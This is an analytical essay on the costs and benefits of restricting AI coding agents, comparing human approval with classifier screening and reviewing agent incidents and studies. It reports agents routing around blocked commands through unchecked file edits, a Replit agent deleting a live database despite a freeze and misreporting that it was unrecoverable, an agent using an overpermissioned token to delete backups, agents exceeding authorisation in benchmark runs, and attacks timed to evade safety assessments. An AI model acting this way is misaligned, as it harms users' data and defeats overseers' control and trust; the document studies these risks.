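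In the experiment with planted commands mentioned earlier, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what looked like a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands on average, but their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering the same kind of question many times. The classifier caught 89% regardless of session length.

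The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. An engineer working on a live system might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, approvers would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier.

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. To gain those 0.6 percentage points, the firm would have had to interrupt someone for every action.

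Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and might have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the two modes could be equally harmful overall if the safety systems flagged automatic sessions 2.6 times as often.

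At organisations that had adopted automatic screening, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). If the prompts caused the whole difference, their performance tax would be 20%. But the users who switched may already have been more productive. Pull requests are also only a rough measure of value, since one large change can be worth more than ten small ones.

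These figures would change the earlier example of a firm with three settings for its agents, which assumed that full approval cuts the annual chance of a ruinous failure from 2% to 0.1%. If approvers stopped 13.6% of failures, the chance would fall only to 1.7%. Screening that stopped 89% would reduce it to 0.2%.

| Setting | Annual gain | Chance of failure | Value of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
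| Approval, 13.6% caught | $1.0 million | 1.73% | $13.8 million |
| Automatic screening, 89% caught | $1.4 million | 0.22% | $32.5 million |
| Unattended running | $1.6 million | 2% | $22.7 million |

Approval would then be worse than screening on both output and safety, so no price for a failure could justify it. It would even be worse than leaving the agents unattended, because the firm would give up more than a third of its gains for very little protection. This assumes that reviewers catch ruinous failures as often as they caught the planted commands, which nobody has tested.

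### Why the classifier's miss rates differ

Other tests of Claude Code's automatic screening have produced very different miss rates.

| What the classifier had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had authorised | 17% |
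| Actions on ambiguous tasks that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| All actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

Anthropic published the first and fourth of these rates in March 2026. The 17% comes from a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

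The two highest rates come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. The requests made the user's aim clear but left the target, the scale or the risk vague, and the classifier was weakest on this kind of request in Anthropic's own test. Whether the agent may delete five old servers or only two, for example, depends on what the user meant, while a command to publish a secret file looks dangerous whatever the user said.

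The test also counted actions that the classifier never saw. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, and such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The two miss rates imply that even a perfect classifier would have missed about 36% of the harmful actions, because agents carried them out through these unchecked edits. Version control can restore an edited file, but it may not undo the edit's effects elsewhere.

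Ambiguity also raises false blocks. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, but 31.9% in the stress test. If 1 in 100 of a firm's harmless actions were as ambiguous as those in the stress test, and the rest resembled the work of Anthropic's staff, the classifier would block about 0.7% overall. Misses could rise much more, because ambiguous requests probably cause a large share of the harmful actions that agents take by mistake.

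Part of the classifier's miss rate comes from a design choice. Its quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 staff actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second check removed nearly all of those false blocks but raised the miss rate to 17%.

For the firm in the example, screening is better than running the agent unattended if it misses fewer than about 71% of ruinous failures. Every miss rate from Anthropic is far below that limit, but the 81% from the stress test is above it. A firm whose staff give agents vague instructions about live systems therefore cannot rely on the lower figures. It could ask staff for more precise instructions, or put the most dangerous systems out of the agent's reach. A lower catch rate also means the risk must be higher before a review is worth its cost.

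Screening has spread well beyond the setting of these tests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start with it by default. In October, Anthropic announced that screening would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The August data covers only Claude Code.

### How often agents interrupt their users

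Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small AI model that reviews actions not already covered by Cursor's sandbox and lists of safe commands. The model can open the files involved, so it can check what a script does before letting it run, but Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands.

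Cursor's model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, the agent can often use the model's explanation to find a safer route, and only about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which suggests that much of that blocking was avoidable. But Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the model allows actions it should block, so their figures don't show how much protection remains.

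Cursor's 4% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. Cursor's figure counts every block, justified or not, as a share of the actions its model reviews, while Anthropic's is the share of harmless actions that were wrongly blocked.

### Autonomy grows with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how much freedom users give Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. The share rises above 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of unofficial notes on the study. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong, a pattern Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy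 rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also describes. That may be a better use of their attention, but these figures do not show whether it prevents more harm.

Requiring frequent approval probably hinders the most skilled users most. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice, compared with 12 for an expert. Requiring approval for every action would therefore interrupt an expert more than twice as often per instruction. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise also ended in verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions, so the extra interruptions would fall on the more productive work.

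The same study found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that organisations would make better use of people's judgement by asking them to approve plans rather than individual commands. People approving a plan cannot catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, so organisations would still need to screen or sandbox individual actions.

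## What do measurements of the safety tax miss?

To decide whether a restriction is worth having, a firm needs to know how much money it costs. Most of the measurements described so far count test points or completed tasks instead, usually over a short period and in an environment where nothing valuable can break. The real cost may be much higher or lower.

### Benchmark points are not money

Suppose a restriction lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%. If the agent tries to match 200 invoices a day and sends its failures to a clerk, the clerk gets 20 a day instead of 10. If the clerk has time for the extra 10, the restriction costs the firm nothing. But if the agent answers customers' requests under a $500,000 contract that requires a success rate of at least 92%, the firm loses the contract because of the same drop.

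Equal steps on a scale can also represent unequal amounts of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026) recalculated these ratings from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The models found 30-minute tasks barely harder than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes. A restriction that cut a model's time horizon from five hours to 30 minutes would therefore reduce its ability much more than one that cut it from 30 minutes to three minutes, although both are tenfold reductions.

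A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark results. Real work evidently requires something that the benchmarks don't measure, so a restriction could make an agent noticeably worse at its job without changing its benchmark score.

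### Code written and work finished

Studies of real work can mislead too if they measure the wrong part of it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review had become a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and brought more requests for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and app downloads did not rise to match.

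The earlier estimate that approval prompts might reduce output by 20% was based on the number of pull requests, which was about 25% higher with automatic screening. If finished work rises at most about half as much as pull requests, as in Chen and Stratton's data, the safety tax on finished work is at most about 12%. It could be close to zero if code that agents finish sooner then waits longer for a reviewer.

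### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A saturated test, on which most models score close to the maximum, can hide a tax that would appear on harder work. Suppose a restriction lowers an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%, and a single wrong step spoils the whole task. The agent's success rate on five-step tasks falls from 99.5% to 97.5%, which a small test could easily miss. On 200-step tasks, it falls from 82% to 37%.

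Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Harder tests are also expensive. Establishing the difficulty of 50 tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work if two people attempt each task and each attempt takes 32 hours.

Very hard tests also hide the safety tax, because a restriction cannot lower a score that is already zero, even if it makes the failures worse. For example, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

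### Work that nobody attempts

A fixed list of tasks leaves out work that an agent never attempts because it lacks permission. For example, a firm might not let its agent query the sales database. If the list covers only tasks that staff did before they had the agent, the measured safety tax of this restriction may be zero, because nobody had time to run many queries. If the agent had access, staff might have had it run dozens a week.

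Work that nobody would do without AI can be a large part of what agents do. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. Respondents estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This work included building interactive data dashboards and exploring ideas that weren't worth the manual effort.

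But much of this extra work is worth less than the time it would once have taken. METR (2026) describes an engineer who divides the day between documents and pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour, and the engineer writes many more pull requests. Under METR's assumptions about how the engineer values the two, the value of a day's work rises 2.24-fold. Measuring the gain on the old mix of tasks gives only 1.67-fold, because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up. Measuring it on the new mix gives threefold, because it includes pull requests that weren't worth five hours each.

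A restriction that removed the whole speed-up would therefore destroy 55% of the value of the engineer's work. A test based on the old tasks would put the tax at 40%, and one based on the new tasks at 67%. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly, which is doubtful. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work on which the apparent time saving far exceeds the gain in value. If a firm's usage logs are full of such tasks, an estimate based on the logs will overstate the loss from a restriction.

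### Unrestricted agents lose output too

The size of the safety tax depends on how much work the unrestricted agent completes over time. If it completes 100 tasks a week and a restriction reduces that to 95, the measured tax is 5%. But if the unrestricted agent damages a shared system twice a year, and work stops for a week and a half each time, it completes only 4,900 tasks a year. If the restriction prevents this damage, the restricted agent completes 4,940. A test that starts each task in a fresh environment misses this effect because the damage is erased before the next task.

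Clean-up also takes people's time. Some staff in Anthropic's survey spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or tidy its code. A study that counted only the agent's output would leave out those hours.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

If a firm asks its staff how much a restriction slows them down, their answers may be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers listed real tasks from large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers who could use AI mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude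 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' own estimate implies that a ban on AI would have made their tasks take 25% longer, whereas the measured result implies that a ban would have cut the time by 16%. The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI.

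The developers misjudged how long a task would have taken otherwise, which nobody can observe. The trial doesn't show that people can't tell how long a task took, because the developers also reported their own working times. Anyone who estimates how much a permission prompt slows work has to guess in the same way how long the work would have taken without it.

The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools are long out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

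METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20% using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that were deliberately chosen to give a high estimate. A trial of permission prompts could be skewed in the same way, since the people who most dislike prompts would be the first to withdraw.

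Surveys are easier to run but again rely on guesswork. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, but the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times by their own estimates, depending on how the question was phrased. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Records of agents' work are also inconclusive. From the transcripts of seven staff members, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, and treated these as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

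A newer design lets everyone use AI, which removes participants' main reason to withdraw. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A firm could adapt this pilot by giving everyone the same model but different permissions. But a firm that sets a single task cannot learn what people would have chosen to do with more access.

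### How people and agents adapt to a rule

The burden and benefit of a restriction both change after a firm introduces it. Besides turning permission prompts off, many users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such rules by June 2026. Of these, 5% had approved every command, and another 43% had approved any program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly as much.

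Suppose an approval rule initially produces 100 prompts a day that take 30 seconds each, and people catch 17% of dangerous commands. The rule takes 50 minutes a day. Six months later, users have approved 80% of commands in advance, so it takes ten minutes a day. If dangerous commands are as common among the pre-approved ones as among the rest, people now catch only 3.4% of all dangerous commands. A study in the first week would overstate both the time the rule takes and the share of dangerous commands people catch. A first-week study of a sandbox might overstate only the time it takes, because engineers do most of the configuration at the start.

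Agents adapt too, for instance by rebuilding a missing tool or by editing a file when a command fails. This recovers some of the lost output but can bring back some of the risk.

Comparing a firm's output before and after a new rule may not isolate the rule's effect, because other things change too. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A firm that had tightened its permissions that month might have attributed the decline to the new rule.

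### The value of waiting

Measurements of the tax also leave out reversibility. A firm can lift a restriction later, but it cannot take back customer records once an agent has published them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the same asymmetry in decisions about land. A government can develop a preserved wilderness later, but it cannot undo the development. If it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

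Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so it should count that lost option as a cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that the book led economists to ask how the two arguments were related.

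For example, a firm could earn an extra $1 million a year for two years by giving its agents access to customer records. There is a 40% chance that the agents have a flaw that would leak the records in the first year of access, at a cost of $3 million. The firm would then withdraw access, but the records would stay public. If the firm waits a year, it can test the agents on invented data and find out whether the flaw exists.

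| Plan | Agents are safe (60%) | Agents are flawed (40%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give access now | $2 million | −$2 million | $0.4 million |
| Wait a year, then give access only if the agents are safe | $1 million | 0 | $0.6 million |
| Never give access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that compared only the first and last plans would give access now. Waiting is better by $0.2 million, even for a firm that cares only about the average result. Waiting gives up $1 million if the agents are safe but avoids a net loss of $2 million if they are not. A conventional measurement of the safety tax would include the lost $1 million but not the avoided loss.

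Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how the two option values differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to a firm that keeps the restriction for the first year. With the tests, that firm could expect $0.6 million. Without them, it would do best never to give access and would earn nothing, so the quasi-option value is $0.6 million. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting over giving access now. The firm could expect $0.4 million from giving access now, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is $0.2 million.

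If the tests miss a quarter of flaws, waiting is no better than giving access now, and if they miss more, it is worse. Giving access now would also be better if a leak cost only $500,000, because it would earn an expected $1.4 million, far more than waiting. If the access were useful for ten years instead of two, both plans would earn $4.8 million more, ignoring interest, so the longer period would not change the difference between them.

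### What an organisation forgoes by waiting

Waiting can also prevent learning, because some flaws appear only in real use and people learn what to delegate partly by delegating. Anthropic's engineers said they started with simple tasks and handed over harder ones as they came to trust Claude. In the example, giving access now becomes the better plan if a year's experience would raise the second year's gain by more than a third. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain from Claude when surveyed, up from 20% a year earlier. But Claude also improved during that year, and the figures are self-reported.

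An organisation that does not deploy agents collects no records of their mistakes, and it would need those records to judge the risk. But some of Anthropic's engineers worried that relying on Claude would erode the skills they need to check its code. If they are right, using agents could eventually make reviewers less effective.

A small trial can often provide most of the learning at much less risk. Suppose the firm has no useful tests and gives its agents access to only a tenth of the records in the first year, which reduces both the gain and the possible damage to a tenth. If the trial would reveal any flaw that exists, the firm can expect to earn $0.58 million over the two years, almost as much as if it waited for perfect tests. But a flaw might stay hidden in a small trial and appear only after the firm gives full access.

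### What a better study would record

A better study would randomly assign permission levels to whole teams using the same AI model, so that people could not hold back particular tasks. Researchers would compare teams by the level they were originally assigned, even if some later weakened their rules, because workarounds are part of a rule's effect. If output typically varies between teams by 30%, the study would need about 140 teams at each level for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, and about 560 for a 5% difference.

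The researchers would estimate the value of finished work, including unplanned work, and subtract the time people spent on approvals, configuration and clean-up. METR recommends asking managers about the value of AI-assisted work because they may be less biased than the people who do it. Ideally, these managers would not know which permission level each team had.

Serious failures would probably be too rare to compare directly across permission levels. To tell a 2% annual chance of failure from a 0.5% chance, researchers would need to follow about 860 firms at each level for a year. They should also record near misses, meaning actions that could have caused harm but that someone stopped or that happened to do no damage. Each near miss needs a severity score and an estimate of the damage it could have done, since fifty overwritten scratch files matter less than one deleted customer database.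 The logs must be equally thorough at every permission level. Otherwise, the strictest level could look the most dangerous only because people examine more of the agents' actions there.

The study should probably last at least a year, so that teams can finish projects and settle into their workarounds. New models will appear during that time, and the researchers should switch every team to a new model on the same day.

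## How likely and how large are ruinous failures?

The clearest case of autonomous software nearly destroying a company predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a trading program kept sending unintended orders. AI agents have since deleted important data at smaller companies, but in the best-known cases the owners recovered it.

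| Incident | What made it possible | Immediate loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Trading without an automatic stop | More than $460 million | Survived through a $400 million rescue |
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent for development work could change a live database | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Data recovered |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An access token with excessive permissions | The live database and its backups | Data recovered |
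| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Human error and a failed backup, according to the broadcaster | The finished edit of a television season | Recut, with the launch moved to 2027 |

### How Knight Capital nearly failed

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to an incomplete software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The old function should have stopped once it filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had broken that check and nobody had retested it. The server generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. This left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it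 had bought and shares it had sold without owning them.

Knight had given the program access to the market without any automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

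A month earlier, the company had equity (assets minus debts) of $1.497 billion, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012). The loss was only 31% of that, yet it nearly closed the firm. Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that customers and trading partners had lost confidence, and it might have lost the short-term funding it needed every day. On 6 August, investors agreed to supply $400 million in return for shares equal to about 73% of the company.

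A firm may therefore fail after losing far less than the equity in its accounts. If the firm in the earlier example had $10 million of equity and failed after losing the same share of it as Knight did, a $3.1 million loss would ruin it, and the $4 million cap on failures considered earlier would not protect it. Knight depended unusually heavily on its partners' daily confidence, though, so a firm with long-term funding could probably survive a larger loss.

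### Deletions that turned out to be recoverable

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had access to the database. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, a temporary loss might have become permanent.

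PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar failure on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details, according to the technology site Gizmochina. The agent searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The token carried much wider permissions than PocketOS had intended. The volume held both the live database and the backups, so the deletion destroyed both, and the newest remaining backup was about three months old.

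*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described 30 hours of chaos. According to PC Gamer, Railway eventually recovered a more recent backup, and PocketOS returned to normal. The size of the loss depended on what Railway could recover. If it had recovered nothing, PocketOS could have lost three months of customers' records to the same command, and perhaps the business.

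The television case probably does not belong in a list of agent failures. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim weeks before the premiere. Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survives, so editors can rebuild the season. TV4 is not a neutral investigator, but its account is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

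### Splitting the risk into three parts

None of these cases shows how often such failures happen. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose breaking the question into parts that a firm could estimate separately:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

*P*(*F*) is the chance that the system fails, for instance by proposing a destructive command. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that such a failure causes harm when the system runs at automation level *A*. *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average size of that harm. The three settings in the earlier example fit this form. If agents attempt something ruinous in 2% of years, and unattended running lets through every attempt, screening a quarter and full approval a twentieth, then the annual chances are the 2%, 0.5% and 0.1% in that example.

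The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly people notice a failure. Because the level is the highest score, quick detection cannot make up for the lack of an override. Srivastava and Sah also prove that if every failed output that runs causes harm, the chance of harm equals the share of failed outputs that run. A firm can measure that share by planting errors, as Anthropic did in the experiment described earlier.

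In one worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. If 85% of failures cause harm, the lender expects to lose $1.275 million a month. If reviewers cut that share to 15%, it expects to lose $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, they would save the lender a net $950,000 a month.

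Srivastava and Sah apply the method to Knight. They put its automation level at 0.9, assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and estimate the maximum loss at $500 million. The expected loss then matches the actual loss, which they give as $440 million, only if the chance of failure is about 98%. They also imagine a Knight with an automation level of 0.3, approval for unusual orders, and a switch that halts trading within five minutes. They assume these changes would cut the chance of harm to 15%, which lowers the expected loss to $74 million, a reduction of 83%.

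That calculation uses no measured probabilities. If the chance of harm had fallen only to 30%, the reduction would have been 67%. The 98% figure is even more doubtful, because it treats one actual loss as if it were an average. A company with a 1% chance of such a failure would have lost just as much if the failure had happened.

Better testing has a larger benefit on the same figures. If testing had cut the chance of failure to 10%, the expected loss would have fallen by 90% to $45 million. Srivastava and Sah conclude that Knight should have put much more of its budget into controls on deployment, but that depends on what each measure cost. The size of the loss is a stronger argument for a halt switch. If Knight's losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million, or 3% of its equity.

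Separating the factors assumes that automation does not change the chance of failure. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that it might, since Knight's high level of automation may have discouraged thorough testing. A firm that gives more freedom to agents that do well in tests would have the opposite problem, because its most automated systems would look safer than a weaker agent would be with the same freedom.

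### How long a clean record has to be

A firm could try to estimate its risk from its own record instead. As before, a firm with an annual chance of failure *p* gets through *n* years without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

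*p* = 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, the firm would need about 600 agent-years without a ruinous failure to confirm with 95% confidence that screening keeps the annual chance of one to 0.5% or less. An agent-year is a year in which one firm runs its agents. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement by more than half.

| Annual chance to confirm | Agent-years needed with no failures | With one failure |
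|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (full approval) | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.5% (screening) | 600 | 950 |
| 2% (unattended running) | 150 | 240 |

A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% a year would have a 95% chance of failing the 600-year test, which allows no failures. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 5,700 a year. Shorter records are weak evidence. After 20 years without a failure, the firm could not rule out an annual risk of 14%. The chance of such a record would be 90% with screening and 67% with unattended agents, so it would barely help the firm tell the two apart.

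An agent that takes millions of actions a year provides fewer independent trials than actions, because actions within one task depend on each other. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated actions do not count as extra independent trials. A million file edits in a test folder also reveal little about what an agent would do with a token that can delete the company's backups.

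### Why even 600 years may not be enough

If 600 firms shared their records, they could collect 600 agent-years of experience in one year. But AI companies replace their models often. If a new version arrived every three months, the firms would have only 150 agent-years on each, enough to rule out an annual risk above 2% but not one of 0.5%. Experience with the old version helps only if the new one behaves similarly in the situations that matter. Models can differ sharply in those situations, as they did in the live database tests described earlier.

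Shared causes distort the calculation more. Suppose all 600 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update ruins every one of them. In 99 years out of 100, none of them fails. Applying the rule of three to such a year would put the risk at no more than 0.5%, although each firm's actual risk is 1%. For the shared fault, the 600 firms count as only one trial. Errors that cluster within a firm also reduce the number of independent trials.

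An attacker can defeat the test altogether. Singh considers someone who can interfere with a system but leaves it alone until it has passed its safety assessment. Until then, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no statistical test can detect the threat, however long it runs. If nobody checks the system afterwards, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

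*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ),

where *H* is the number of tasks after approval, *v* and *p* are the chances of harm per task with and without the attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. Suppose an attack raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 10%, and safe systems pass at least 95% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the attacker can then cause at least 94 extra harmful events. A stricter test does not reduce that number unless it also approves fewer safe systems.

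Continued monitoring can help with risks that a longer test wouldn't address. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked. Part of that reduction came from the system carrying out fewer tasks. A clean record can at best put an upper bound on the risk of accidents, so a firm whose agents read emails or web pages from strangers also has to consider attacks that have not started yet.

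### Agents that exceed their authority

Because ruinous losses are rare, researchers often study a much more common event, an agent doing something that its user did not authorise. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there in the user's name. The test environment made both permitted and forbidden actions possible, so only the agent's own judgement could stop it from exceeding its authorisation.

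The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference. A person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with the AI judge in 97 of them about whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

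Of these oversteps, 36.6% occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion, and the agent also deletes a few promotional messages itself. The researchers sorted harms by type and did not estimate their size, so an overstep in one of the other tasks does not necessarily imply a large loss.

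Agents were not clearly more careful when overstepping would do harm. In pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether it would, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would do harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than the rest (14.0% compared with 21.6%). This gap remained after adjusting for the model and the subject of the task, but the reason may be that agents asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

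Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. Their results do not support that rate for ordinary work, because they built every task around a known way of going wrong. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, whereas longer assignments would give an agent more chances to overstep.

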